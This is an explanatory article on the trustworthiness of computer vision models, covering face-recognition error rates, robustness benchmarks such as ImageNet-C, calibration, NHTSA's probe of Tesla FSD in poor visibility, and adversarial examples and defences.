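# Trustworthiness of Computer Vision Models: Security, Robustness, Privacy and Societal Impact

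## What trustworthiness means for a vision model

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images. Its models name the object in a photograph, draw boxes around the pedestrians in a car's camera feed, compare two faces, or answer a typed question about a scene. Researchers have mostly ranked such models by accuracy, the share of test images on which the output is correct. But a model that scores well on clear photographs may fail in fog. Somebody may be able to fool it on purpose or extract its training photographs from it, and its mistakes may fall mainly on one group of people. Researchers and regulators discuss these problems under the heading of trustworthiness, which they usually divide into some version of robustness, security, privacy and societal impact, with fairness treated either as part of societal impact or as a separate dimension.

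### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high takes 150,528 numbers. A vision model is a sequence of arithmetic steps, called layers, that starts from this grid. Each layer multiplies its input by stored values called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Large models have hundreds of millions of weights or more.

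The larger part of the sequence is the backbone. It outputs an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that represents the image. Similar images get similar embeddings, but what counts as similar depends on the task the developers trained the model for. A good face model gives similar embeddings to two photographs of the same woman with and without glasses, while a model for sorting glasses should give them very different ones.

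The next step depends on the task. A classifier computes one score per class from the embedding, converts the scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and outputs the class with the highest probability. A detector does much the same for many regions of the image and also outputs four numbers for each region that give the position and size of a box. To compare two faces, a system computes their embeddings a and b and then a match score, often the cosine similarity a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. A vision-language model passes the image's embeddings to a language model, which generates text one fragment at a time.

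Developers set a model's weights by training it. They assemble a training set, which for a classifier is a large collection of correctly labeled images. They also choose a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. A training program computes the loss on a batch of images, uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Face models use losses that fall as the model's outputs for photographs of the same person get closer together and its outputs for photographs of different people get farther apart.

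Much of the trouble with trustworthiness arises because the ordinary training loss, −log p, has no term for performance in fog, resistance to attack, privacy of the training images or an even spread of mistakes. A model may still acquire some of these properties if they happen to lower the loss on the training set, and developers can change the loss to include them.

### A gate at an airport

Some airport gates compare a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. The traveller puts the passport on a reader, and a camera takes a live picture. Software finds and aligns the face in both pictures, computes an embedding for each and then a match score, and the gate opens if the score reaches a decision threshold T. Training does not determine what T should be. *Face Recognition*, a talk by Grother (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes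 the same process and says that the system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy.

The policy concerns two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold T, which lets a stranger through. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below T, which keeps the rightful holder out. Raising T reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

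The gate can fail in at least five quite different ways. It fails on robustness when late sun behind the traveller under-exposes the face, which moves the live embedding away from the passport's and drops the score below T. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of pose, illumination, blur and resolution within which face recognition works. This range can be narrow, and in his slides the head can turn only five degrees to the left or right.

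Disguise is a security problem because an impostor, unlike sunlight, adapts to the camera. Someone with a stolen passport may use make-up or a mask to raise the match score, which Grother calls spoofing, and may try again after a failure.

A privacy failure can happen even when the gate works perfectly. The company that trained the backbone used photographs of people who may never have been to this airport. An outsider with access to the model may be able to establish that a particular person's photograph was among them, or to reconstruct a rough likeness. Fairness fails when false matches are much more common in some groups than in others. In Grother's slides, one algorithm at a single threshold had false match rates among men aged 20 to 35 that ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born.

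Travellers whom the gate wrongly stops wait for an officer, and some miss a flight. The size of this societal impact depends on the number of travellers, the staffing of the hall and what the officers do next, all of which are outside the model.

### The four parts of a dimension

Each of these failures corresponds to a dimension of trustworthiness. A usable definition of a dimension states the property wanted, the conditions under which it must hold, the metric, and the people whose interests it protects. For poor light, the gate must admit rightful passport holders in all the lighting that occurs there over a year. The metric is the false non-match rate on pictures taken in that lighting, at a fixed false match rate, and the people protected are mostly honest travellers. For the disguise, the gate must keep impostors out, under conditions that include an attacker with specified knowledge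 and resources. The natural metric is the share of attempts that succeed, and the definition protects the state and the passport's real owner.

A score means very little if one of the four is missing. Grother illustrates this for the metric with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 gives the pair a match score of 0.4118, and one from 2014 gives it 0.562. The lower score is the stronger match, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score that high with the newer algorithm, compared with about one in 500 with the older one. Error rates are better than raw scores, but a single error rate can also mislead, since a gate that opens for everybody has a false non-match rate of zero.

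Test conditions matter at least as much. NIST runs a continuing public test of face recognition algorithms, and Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) summarises the results as of October 2026. When the test compared visa photographs with pictures taken by staff at border posts, the best algorithm wrongly rejected 0.14% of genuine pairs, at a false match rate of one in a million. When it compared border pictures with pictures from unattended kiosks, the best figure was 3.34%, even though this test allowed ten times as many false matches. The median rejection rate was 0.78% in the first comparison and 13.17% in the second. In a hall with 10,000 rightful travellers a day, the best algorithm would wrongly stop 14 people at the first rate and 334 at the second, while the median algorithm would stop 78 and 1,317. Neurotechnology sells face recognition and advertises its own rank on the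 page, though the best figures here belong to competitors. An unattended passport gate probably falls somewhere between the two set-ups, and a buyer could not work out where from the 0.14% figure alone. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST says that accuracy figures should always come with realistic test sets and details of the method.

Leaving out the property causes a subtler confusion, because readers can mistake a low error rate for evidence of security. A false match rate of one in a million, for example, is measured on routine photographs of different people who were not trying to look like each other. It is relevant to an impostor who uses a borrowed passport without a disguise, but the success rate of a careful disguise remains unknown.

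An average error rate can be good enough for the organization using a system but not for everyone the system is used on. The single threshold on Grother's slides had a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000, which may be adequate for the agency that runs the border. But if a man comes from a region where the rate is 1 in 1,550, a stranger from the same region could use his passport far more easily than the average suggests.

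*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as trustworthy to a stated contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract, which includes the context of use. Without a contract, the word "trustworthy" is incomplete. The paper also sets conditions for a good test result to support a claim of trustworthiness: the test data must represent the setting, the setting must not shift much over time, and a pass must imply that the model can keep the contract. The kiosk results show how much can depend on the match between data and setting alone.

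### Three published lists

*Trustworthy AI in the Era of Foundation Models*, a tutorial by Chen and Xiao at the 2023 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, groups the problems of vision systems under four headings. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI of any kind, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists seven requirements. The table matches each heading to the concern it mainly covers.

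| Concern | Chen and Xiao | NIST | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | Security | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Natural change in conditions | Robustness | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Personal data | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Unequal treatment | Societal issues | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
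| Danger to life or property | No heading | Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Explanation of outputs | No heading | Explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
| Responsibility for outcomes | No heading | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Human control | No heading | No heading | Human agency and oversight |
| Society and environment | Societal issues | No heading | Societal and environmental well-being |

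All three lists cover attack, natural change, privacy and fairness, but they agree less on other characteristics. In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, Steinle (2025) compared the NIST and EU lists with three others and found no consensus on the exact characteristics, though privacy and fairness appeared repeatedly.

The lists also categorise the same problem differently, which causes more misunderstanding than the gaps do. NIST treats adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to make a model err, as a security matter. The EU group puts resistance to attack in the same requirement as accuracy and reproducibility. *Trustworthy AI*, a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, treats robustness and generalisation as separate aspects, whereas NIST uses the words as synonyms. So "this model is robust" may mean that it copes with fog or that it resists attack,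 and a reader has to check which. NIST also counts the theft of training data as a security concern, while many vision researchers would look for it under privacy.

Chen and Xiao's headings have no obvious place for the officer who can overrule the gate or for the traveller's means of complaint. That is defensible in a tutorial about models, since oversight and redress belong to the organisation using the model, but an airport that worked only from those headings would overlook both. NIST mentions human intervention when it discusses safety but does not make it a characteristic. The EU guidelines are the broadest, but one of their requirements covers so much that a gate could meet some parts of it and fail others.

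None of the three lists sets a score that a model must reach to pass a gate. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and the EU group followed its guidelines in 2020 with a self-assessment checklist. Of the four parts, the lists name the properties and sometimes the people protected, but leave most of the conditions and metrics to others. NIST adds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, which is hard to reconcile with any single combined score.

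The lists can also change. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. NIST is still revising the text, and it is unclear whether the fairness characteristic will keep its present wording. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, calls trustworthiness a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it, and the NIST revision is a fairly literal example.

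### Trust is something else

Trustworthiness, as used so far, is a property of the system, while trust is an attitude of the people who deal with it. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's willingness to rely on AI where there is risk and uncertainty, and stresses that a system's trustworthiness influences this willingness but does not determine it. The user's expertise and personality also affect it. However, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, some researchers use "trustworthiness" for the impression a system makes on people, which is much closer to trust.

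Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Suppose the airport lowers the threshold T to shorten the queues. More strangers now get through on other people's passports, so the gate is less trustworthy as a border control, but the officers see short queues and a steady run of green lights and trust it more. Suppose the airport then restores the threshold and installs a much better algorithm. The gate is now trustworthy, but the officers remember last year's false alarms and still check every passport by hand. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) links too much trust to the misuse of a technology, and too little to leaving a sound one unused.

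Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted when something else does, such as a polished interface. To separate the two, they propose measuring how far people trust the model, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. The more people's trust changes, the more of it was warranted. At a passport gate, the result would probably depend on which error the experimenters increased. Officers would notice extra false non-matches within the hour because the queue would grow, but they would be less likely to notice extra false matches, because the gate would let those travellers into the country.

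## Robustness to natural changes in the image

Low sun at a passport gate can make face recognition fail, but nobody causes it for that purpose, so an error rate averaged over a year is meaningful. An average over all possible changes would badly understate the danger of an attack, because the attacker picks the worst change.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put this difference into formulas. Take a classifier f, an image x with correct class y, and a set of corruptions c, such as fog or blur, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is

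E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

the chance of a correct answer on a corrupted image, averaged over the corruptions. For robustness to attack, a minimum replaces the average: the lowest accuracy that an attacker can force with a small change made for this classifier.

The average depends on how likely each corruption is where the model is used. Snow never falls on an indoor gate but can affect a car in northern Norway for months, so the same model can have quite different corruption robustness in the two places.

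Out-of-domain robustness is how well accuracy survives a change in the kind of image, such as from photographs to sketches. It is harder to measure than robustness to an added effect such as fog. A tester who adds fog to a photograph can compare the result with the original, so any loss of accuracy must come from the fog. A sketch of a dog has no original to compare it with, and the dog may have been hard to recognise in a photograph too, so a drop in accuracy mixes the effect of the style with the difficulty of the picture.

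### How the tests work

Most of the standard tests start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 simulated common corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, which are separate from its training images. Three add noise, four blur the image, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital, such as heavy JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, giving 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions, partly because earlier work had found that training on one type of blur did not help with others.

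Models often fail such tests because they rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict a class in the training photographs but have little to do with what defines that class. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, a model can lower its loss by responding to green pixels. Noise and blur mainly expose a reliance on fine detail, because they destroy it but leave the object's outline largely intact.

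Two other tests expose a reliance on texture. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes, according to *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025). A sketched elephant has the right outline but no wrinkled grey skin, so a model that recognises elephants by their skin will fail to recognise it.

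Background swaps test whether a model relies on an object's surroundings, such as grass. The tester puts the object in front of a background from another class, and the loss of accuracy indicates how far the model relied on the original background. Shape-texture conflict images test whether a model classifies by shape or by texture. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give the example of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The answer "cat" counts as a decision by shape, and "elephant" as a decision by texture. The score is the share of decisions by shape, so it measures a preference and not accuracy. Hesse and colleagues concede that a higher score is not always better. A model for sorting fabrics, for example, should go by texture.

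### Relative and absolute robustness

Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates on the 15 corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add up a model's error rates on each corruption across the five severities and divide the sum by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. They average the 15 results into the mean corruption error, on which AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scores 76.7. Its gains varied by corruption, with 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightness changes, 66% in fog and 89% behind frosted glass.

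ResNet-50 also had a much lower error rate than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so its better score could partly reflect better recognition rather than robustness. To separate the two, they also computed a relative version of the score, subtracting each model's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing. On this measure, the later networks showed no improvement and even looked slightly worse than AlexNet.

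A simple invented case has the same structure:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Ratio | Drop | Errors per 1,000 corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 20 points | 400 |
| B | 90% | 66% | 0.73 | 24 points | 340 |

Model A is more robust than model B when measured by the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy or by the drop in accuracy, but it makes 60 more errors per 1,000 corrupted images. B is the better choice because it is more accurate whatever share of the images is corrupted. If that share is q, A's accuracy is 80 − 20q percent and B's is 90 − 24q percent, so B leads by 10 − 4q percentage points. The lead shrinks from 10 points when all the images are clean to 6 when all are corrupted.

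A buyer can use the relative figures to see how far a model's accuracy will fall below the advertised clean accuracy in bad weather. A researcher can use them to check whether a new training method protects against corruption in particular, though it is probably safer to compare models with equal clean accuracy. But a bad model can have a good relative figure. One that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time in any weather, so its ratio is a perfect 1.

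Papers do not always make clear whether a robustness score is absolute or relative to accuracy on clean images. Hesse and colleagues divide by clean accuracy in their comparison of 326 models, so a reader who wants a model's accuracy on corrupted images has to multiply its score by its clean accuracy. Even the absolute figure is an average over corruptions, and a user concerned with only one, such as fog, needs the figure for that corruption.

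### Have vision-language models seen the test before?

ImageNet-C and similar benchmarks date from a time when researchers trained mostly on ImageNet, where sketches and heavy blur are rare. Vision-language models train on images from the open web, where both are common. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. It learns from captioned images and classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with the embeddings of the class names. CLIP did much better on sketches and renditions than models trained on ImageNet, either because it had learned what objects look like in a way that carries over to new styles or because its training data included many sketches.

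In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation with CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. For each test sketch, they used the cosine similarity of embeddings to find the most similar training image. CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the closest training image was quite different, and up to 69% when the training set contained a duplicate, but only 3.1% of the sketches had duplicates. They then deleted every training image that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet image does, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some of the tests but stayed high overall, which looked like good evidence of real robustness.

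*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), published a year later by a team with the same first author, identifies a gap in that argument. Deleting the near-copies of a sketched violin leaves other sketches in the training set, and a model can learn from those what sketches are like. The team labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort other images. At least 6.4% of the cleaned training set from 2023 were renditions, about 12 million pictures, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet, or roughly 5,000 pictures. The team then trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all natural. This model did markedly worse on renditions, and the paper concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains.

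The two results are compatible, since the first study removed near-copies and the second removed the style. The second is the better test of whether CLIP can handle styles absent from its training data, but "illusion" is still a bit strong. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on natural images plus several other styles, then tested them on a style left out of training. Compared with training on natural images only, the extra variety raised the score in four of five cases, in one case from 19.5 to 30.1. Training on clipart improved results on sketches, and the reverse was also true. Models trained on pictures similar to the test images still scored higher, so variety closed only part of the gap.

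The same doubt applies to ImageNet-C, because the web is full of blurred and over-compressed photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that are very unlikely to occur even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, another turns it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. The task is easier than in ImageNet-C in one respect, because it has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. A large CLIP-based model scored 99.8% on the clean images, 88.2% on images distorted with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on images with stickers.

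To test whether the distortions had destroyed the information, Li and colleagues trained the model further on images with the same six distortions. The model then reached 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% with stickers, so the distorted images still contained much of the information, which the original model had failed to use.

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory, showing them each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched the best students on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead. The comparison favors the models because, for each distortion, it takes the best of 58 models but the best of only 19 people. Even so, it is hard to explain these results by exposure to similar images. The models' mistakes also overlapped only weakly with people's, and the researchers suspect that the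 models use cues such as background pixels. Relying on such cues would not hurt the models in this test but could cause errors elsewhere.

Exposure to drawings during training explains much of CLIP's success with them, but the best recent models also handle at least some distortions that were probably absent from their training data. For many users, it hardly matters whether a model handles motion blur because it was trained on blurred photographs. The reason matters more for conditions that are rare on the web, such as the view through one factory's infrared camera. A high score on ImageNet-R is weak evidence that a model will work there, so the buyer needs test images from the factory.

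### Knowing when the picture is too poor

Every model makes some mistakes in fog, so doubtful cases are often passed to a person. The system usually identifies these cases by the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. This works only if the confidence reflects how likely the model is to be right. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, about 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.6, and so on.

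The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts N test images into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m is the number of images in bin m, acc_m the share of them that the model classifies correctly, and conf_m their average confidence. Suppose there are 100 images. On 60 of them the average confidence is 0.95 and the model gets 54 right, a share of 0.90. On the other 40 the average confidence is 0.70 and it gets 24 right, a share of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

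Suppose the system accepts the 60 confident answers and sends the other 40 images to an operator. Six of the accepted answers are wrong. Now suppose that in fog the confidences stay the same, but the model gets only 42 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 right. The ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.27. The operator still receives 40 images and has no reason to suspect a problem, but 18 of the accepted answers are now wrong. In practice, confidence may well fall in fog, and the danger is that it falls less than accuracy does. Calibration measured on clear photographs therefore gives little assurance about calibration in fog.

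A low ECE also does not guarantee that a model's confidence separates doubtful cases from the rest. The model in the clear-weather example is right on 78 of 100 images, so it would have an ECE of zero if it reported a confidence of 0.78 for every image.

### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating since October 2024 whether this software works.

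NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage in March 2026, lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's files contained more crashes of this kind, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

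The alleged defect is more the missing or late warning than the poor view. Fog also impairs human sight, but a driver who knows that the cameras can see little may take over. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla of 2 July, NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between when the obstruction appears, when the system recognises it and when it alerts the driver. These figures matter more to a driver than average accuracy because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second.

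Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the problem with glare. NHTSA remains concerned that even the updated software fails to detect poor visibility or to warn in time. When the agency moved the case to the second stage, an engineering analysis, it widened the scope from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million and added six more incidents for review.

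Estimating an error rate in fog and glare from the nine crashes would require the mileage driven in those conditions. The agency has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would allow a crash rate per mile, but monthly totals do not separate out fog and glare. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes could be higher.

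In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions, including those about the individual crashes and photon counting. The investigation was still open then, and the agency had not decided whether the vehicles have a defect.

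## Robustness to deliberately altered images

An attacker can usually make an ordinary image classifier fail with a change too small for people to notice. Because the attacker picks the worst change rather than a typical one, the definition of robustness to attack has to cover every change up to a permitted size.

### What counts as robust

Scale the pixel values of an image x so that they run from 0 to 1, and write f(x) for the model's answer. The model is robust at x, within a perturbation budget ε, if

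f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images at which the model is both robust and correct. A model that labels every image "dog" is robust at every image, but its robust accuracy is 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) express the same condition in terms of attacks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, where an image counts towards robust accuracy only if no change within the attacker's budget produces a wrong class.

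The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. Image files usually store brightness in 255 steps, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change every number by up to four steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few numbers a lot or many numbers slightly. Each image in CIFAR-10, a popular test set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. For these images, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one number by half the brightness range, or all of them by about 2.3 steps each.

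### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs with a linear score. It multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 image by a weight, adds up the products and answers "cat" if the sum is positive. Every weight has size 0.001, but some are positive and some negative. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 raises the numbers that have positive weights and lowers the others, or does the reverse. Each number then shifts the score by less than 0.00002, but all the shifts point the same way, and together they come to

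150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4.

If the score was 2 in favour of "cat", the softmax function gave "cat" a probability of 88%. The attack lowers this to about 41%, so the model's output changes to "dog".

When each pixel value moves up or down by 4/255 at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less than under an attack of the same size. A model can therefore do well on the noisy images in ImageNet-C and still have no resistance to attack.

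Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this linear behaviour is the main cause of the problem. Earlier explanations had focused on nonlinearity and overfitting. Deep networks are not linear as a whole, but close to any one image they are often linear enough for the arithmetic to hold roughly, with the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in place of the weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute this gradient with the same calculus used in training.

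### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts the attacker into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated robustness as an optimisation problem with two opposed parts:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct class and L for the loss. The inner maximization finds the permitted change to each training image that increases the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these altered images. With ε = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training.

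Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with several gradient steps that raise the loss, trimming the change back to the budget after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, note that the usual ten steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation. They trained their best CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its robust accuracy was 74%, a record at the time, whereas ordinary models classify nearly all clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adversarial training also usually causes some loss of accuracy on clean images.

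### A high score can mean a weak attack

The definition covers far more changes than a tester could try, so in practice the tester runs an attack. If the attack finds a change that fools the model, the model is not robust at that image. If the attack fails, there may be no such change, or the attack may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure. Bartoldson and colleagues saved computing time in part of their work by using a single attack of 40 gradient steps, which tends to give accuracies about one percentage point higher than the standard test.

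Much larger errors can arise when a defence rounds the values inside a network to coarse steps. A very small change to the image then usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. But the harmful changes may be as small as before. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes this failure, called gradient masking, as hiding the gradients without addressing the underlying vulnerability.

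*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks meant to make mistakes in robustness evaluation less likely. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

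*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, a gradient attack that sets its own step size. One tries to raise the ordinary loss, and the other targets particular wrong classes with a loss based on differences between class scores. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for a small change that crosses the boundary to another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores, not gradients, so it can sometimes succeed where gradient masking defeats the others. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

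AutoAttack reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of work on robustness testing, Talluri (2026) reports that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. The review also reports that defences that clean each image with a generative model before classifying it had seemed robust, but their measured robustness fell sharply once testers computed the gradients correctly and repeated the random cleaning enough times.

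### The leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It lists each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy, architecture and any extra training data. It accepts only certain kinds of model, because a fixed test works poorly for some designs. Researchers can also submit results from adaptive attacks, which they design for one specific defence, so that the leaderboard can show the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy.

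Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained models in its four main rankings. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test set | Budget | Models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
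| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

On ImageNet, AutoAttack makes the leading model misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise gets right. The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024, so the leaderboard has changed little despite major changes in vision models generally.

The technique in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) leads all four rankings. It adds an operation to each of the best adversarially trained models. When a feature's value inside the network is near its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but that an attack can exploit them. The gains were 1.6 to 2.6 points.

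Those points warrant caution because the new operation passes back a gradient of zero near the average, which can cause gradient masking. Square Attack partly guards against this because it needs no gradients, but an adaptive attack designed around the operation would be a better check. The doubt mostly concerns the small gains, because the underlying models already scored well without the operation.

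In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget for a model that never trained on attacked images. Its units act like coupled oscillators that pull one another towards agreement. They start in random states, so the same image can produce different internal values on each run. Habibi and colleagues therefore used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages over repeated runs. They treat leaderboard scores only as context, and their higher number does not necessarily beat the leaderboard. Under this protocol, their model beat an image-cleaning defence from the family that Talluri describes as collapsing under better tests. They also checked for gradient masking with several other attacks, but the history of randomised defences is a reason to wait for outside tests.

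Even a perfect model might not reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their training runs and predict that accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance with present methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. This estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so the number of years is unreliable, but it suggests that more computing power alone will not solve the problem.

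In a small study, human participants labeled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The remaining images no longer fitted their original labels, including one of a horse that participants no longer identified as a horse. The formal definition of robustness assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct answer. That assumption sometimes fails on images this small, so a model can be marked wrong for giving the same answer as a person.

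### One budget or the whole curve

A leaderboard entry records robustness at a single maximum perturbation size, ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) prefer a curve of robust accuracy against ε, because one model may be more robust to small changes and another to large ones. They ranked the models again at each value of ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places somewhere in the range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

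They also object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the true worst case, and that it does not let testers trade accuracy against computing time. They replace it with attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. Testers choose how much computation to use, and using more can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve after a quick test is already below an established model's curve after a full test, testers can reject the new model without further testing.

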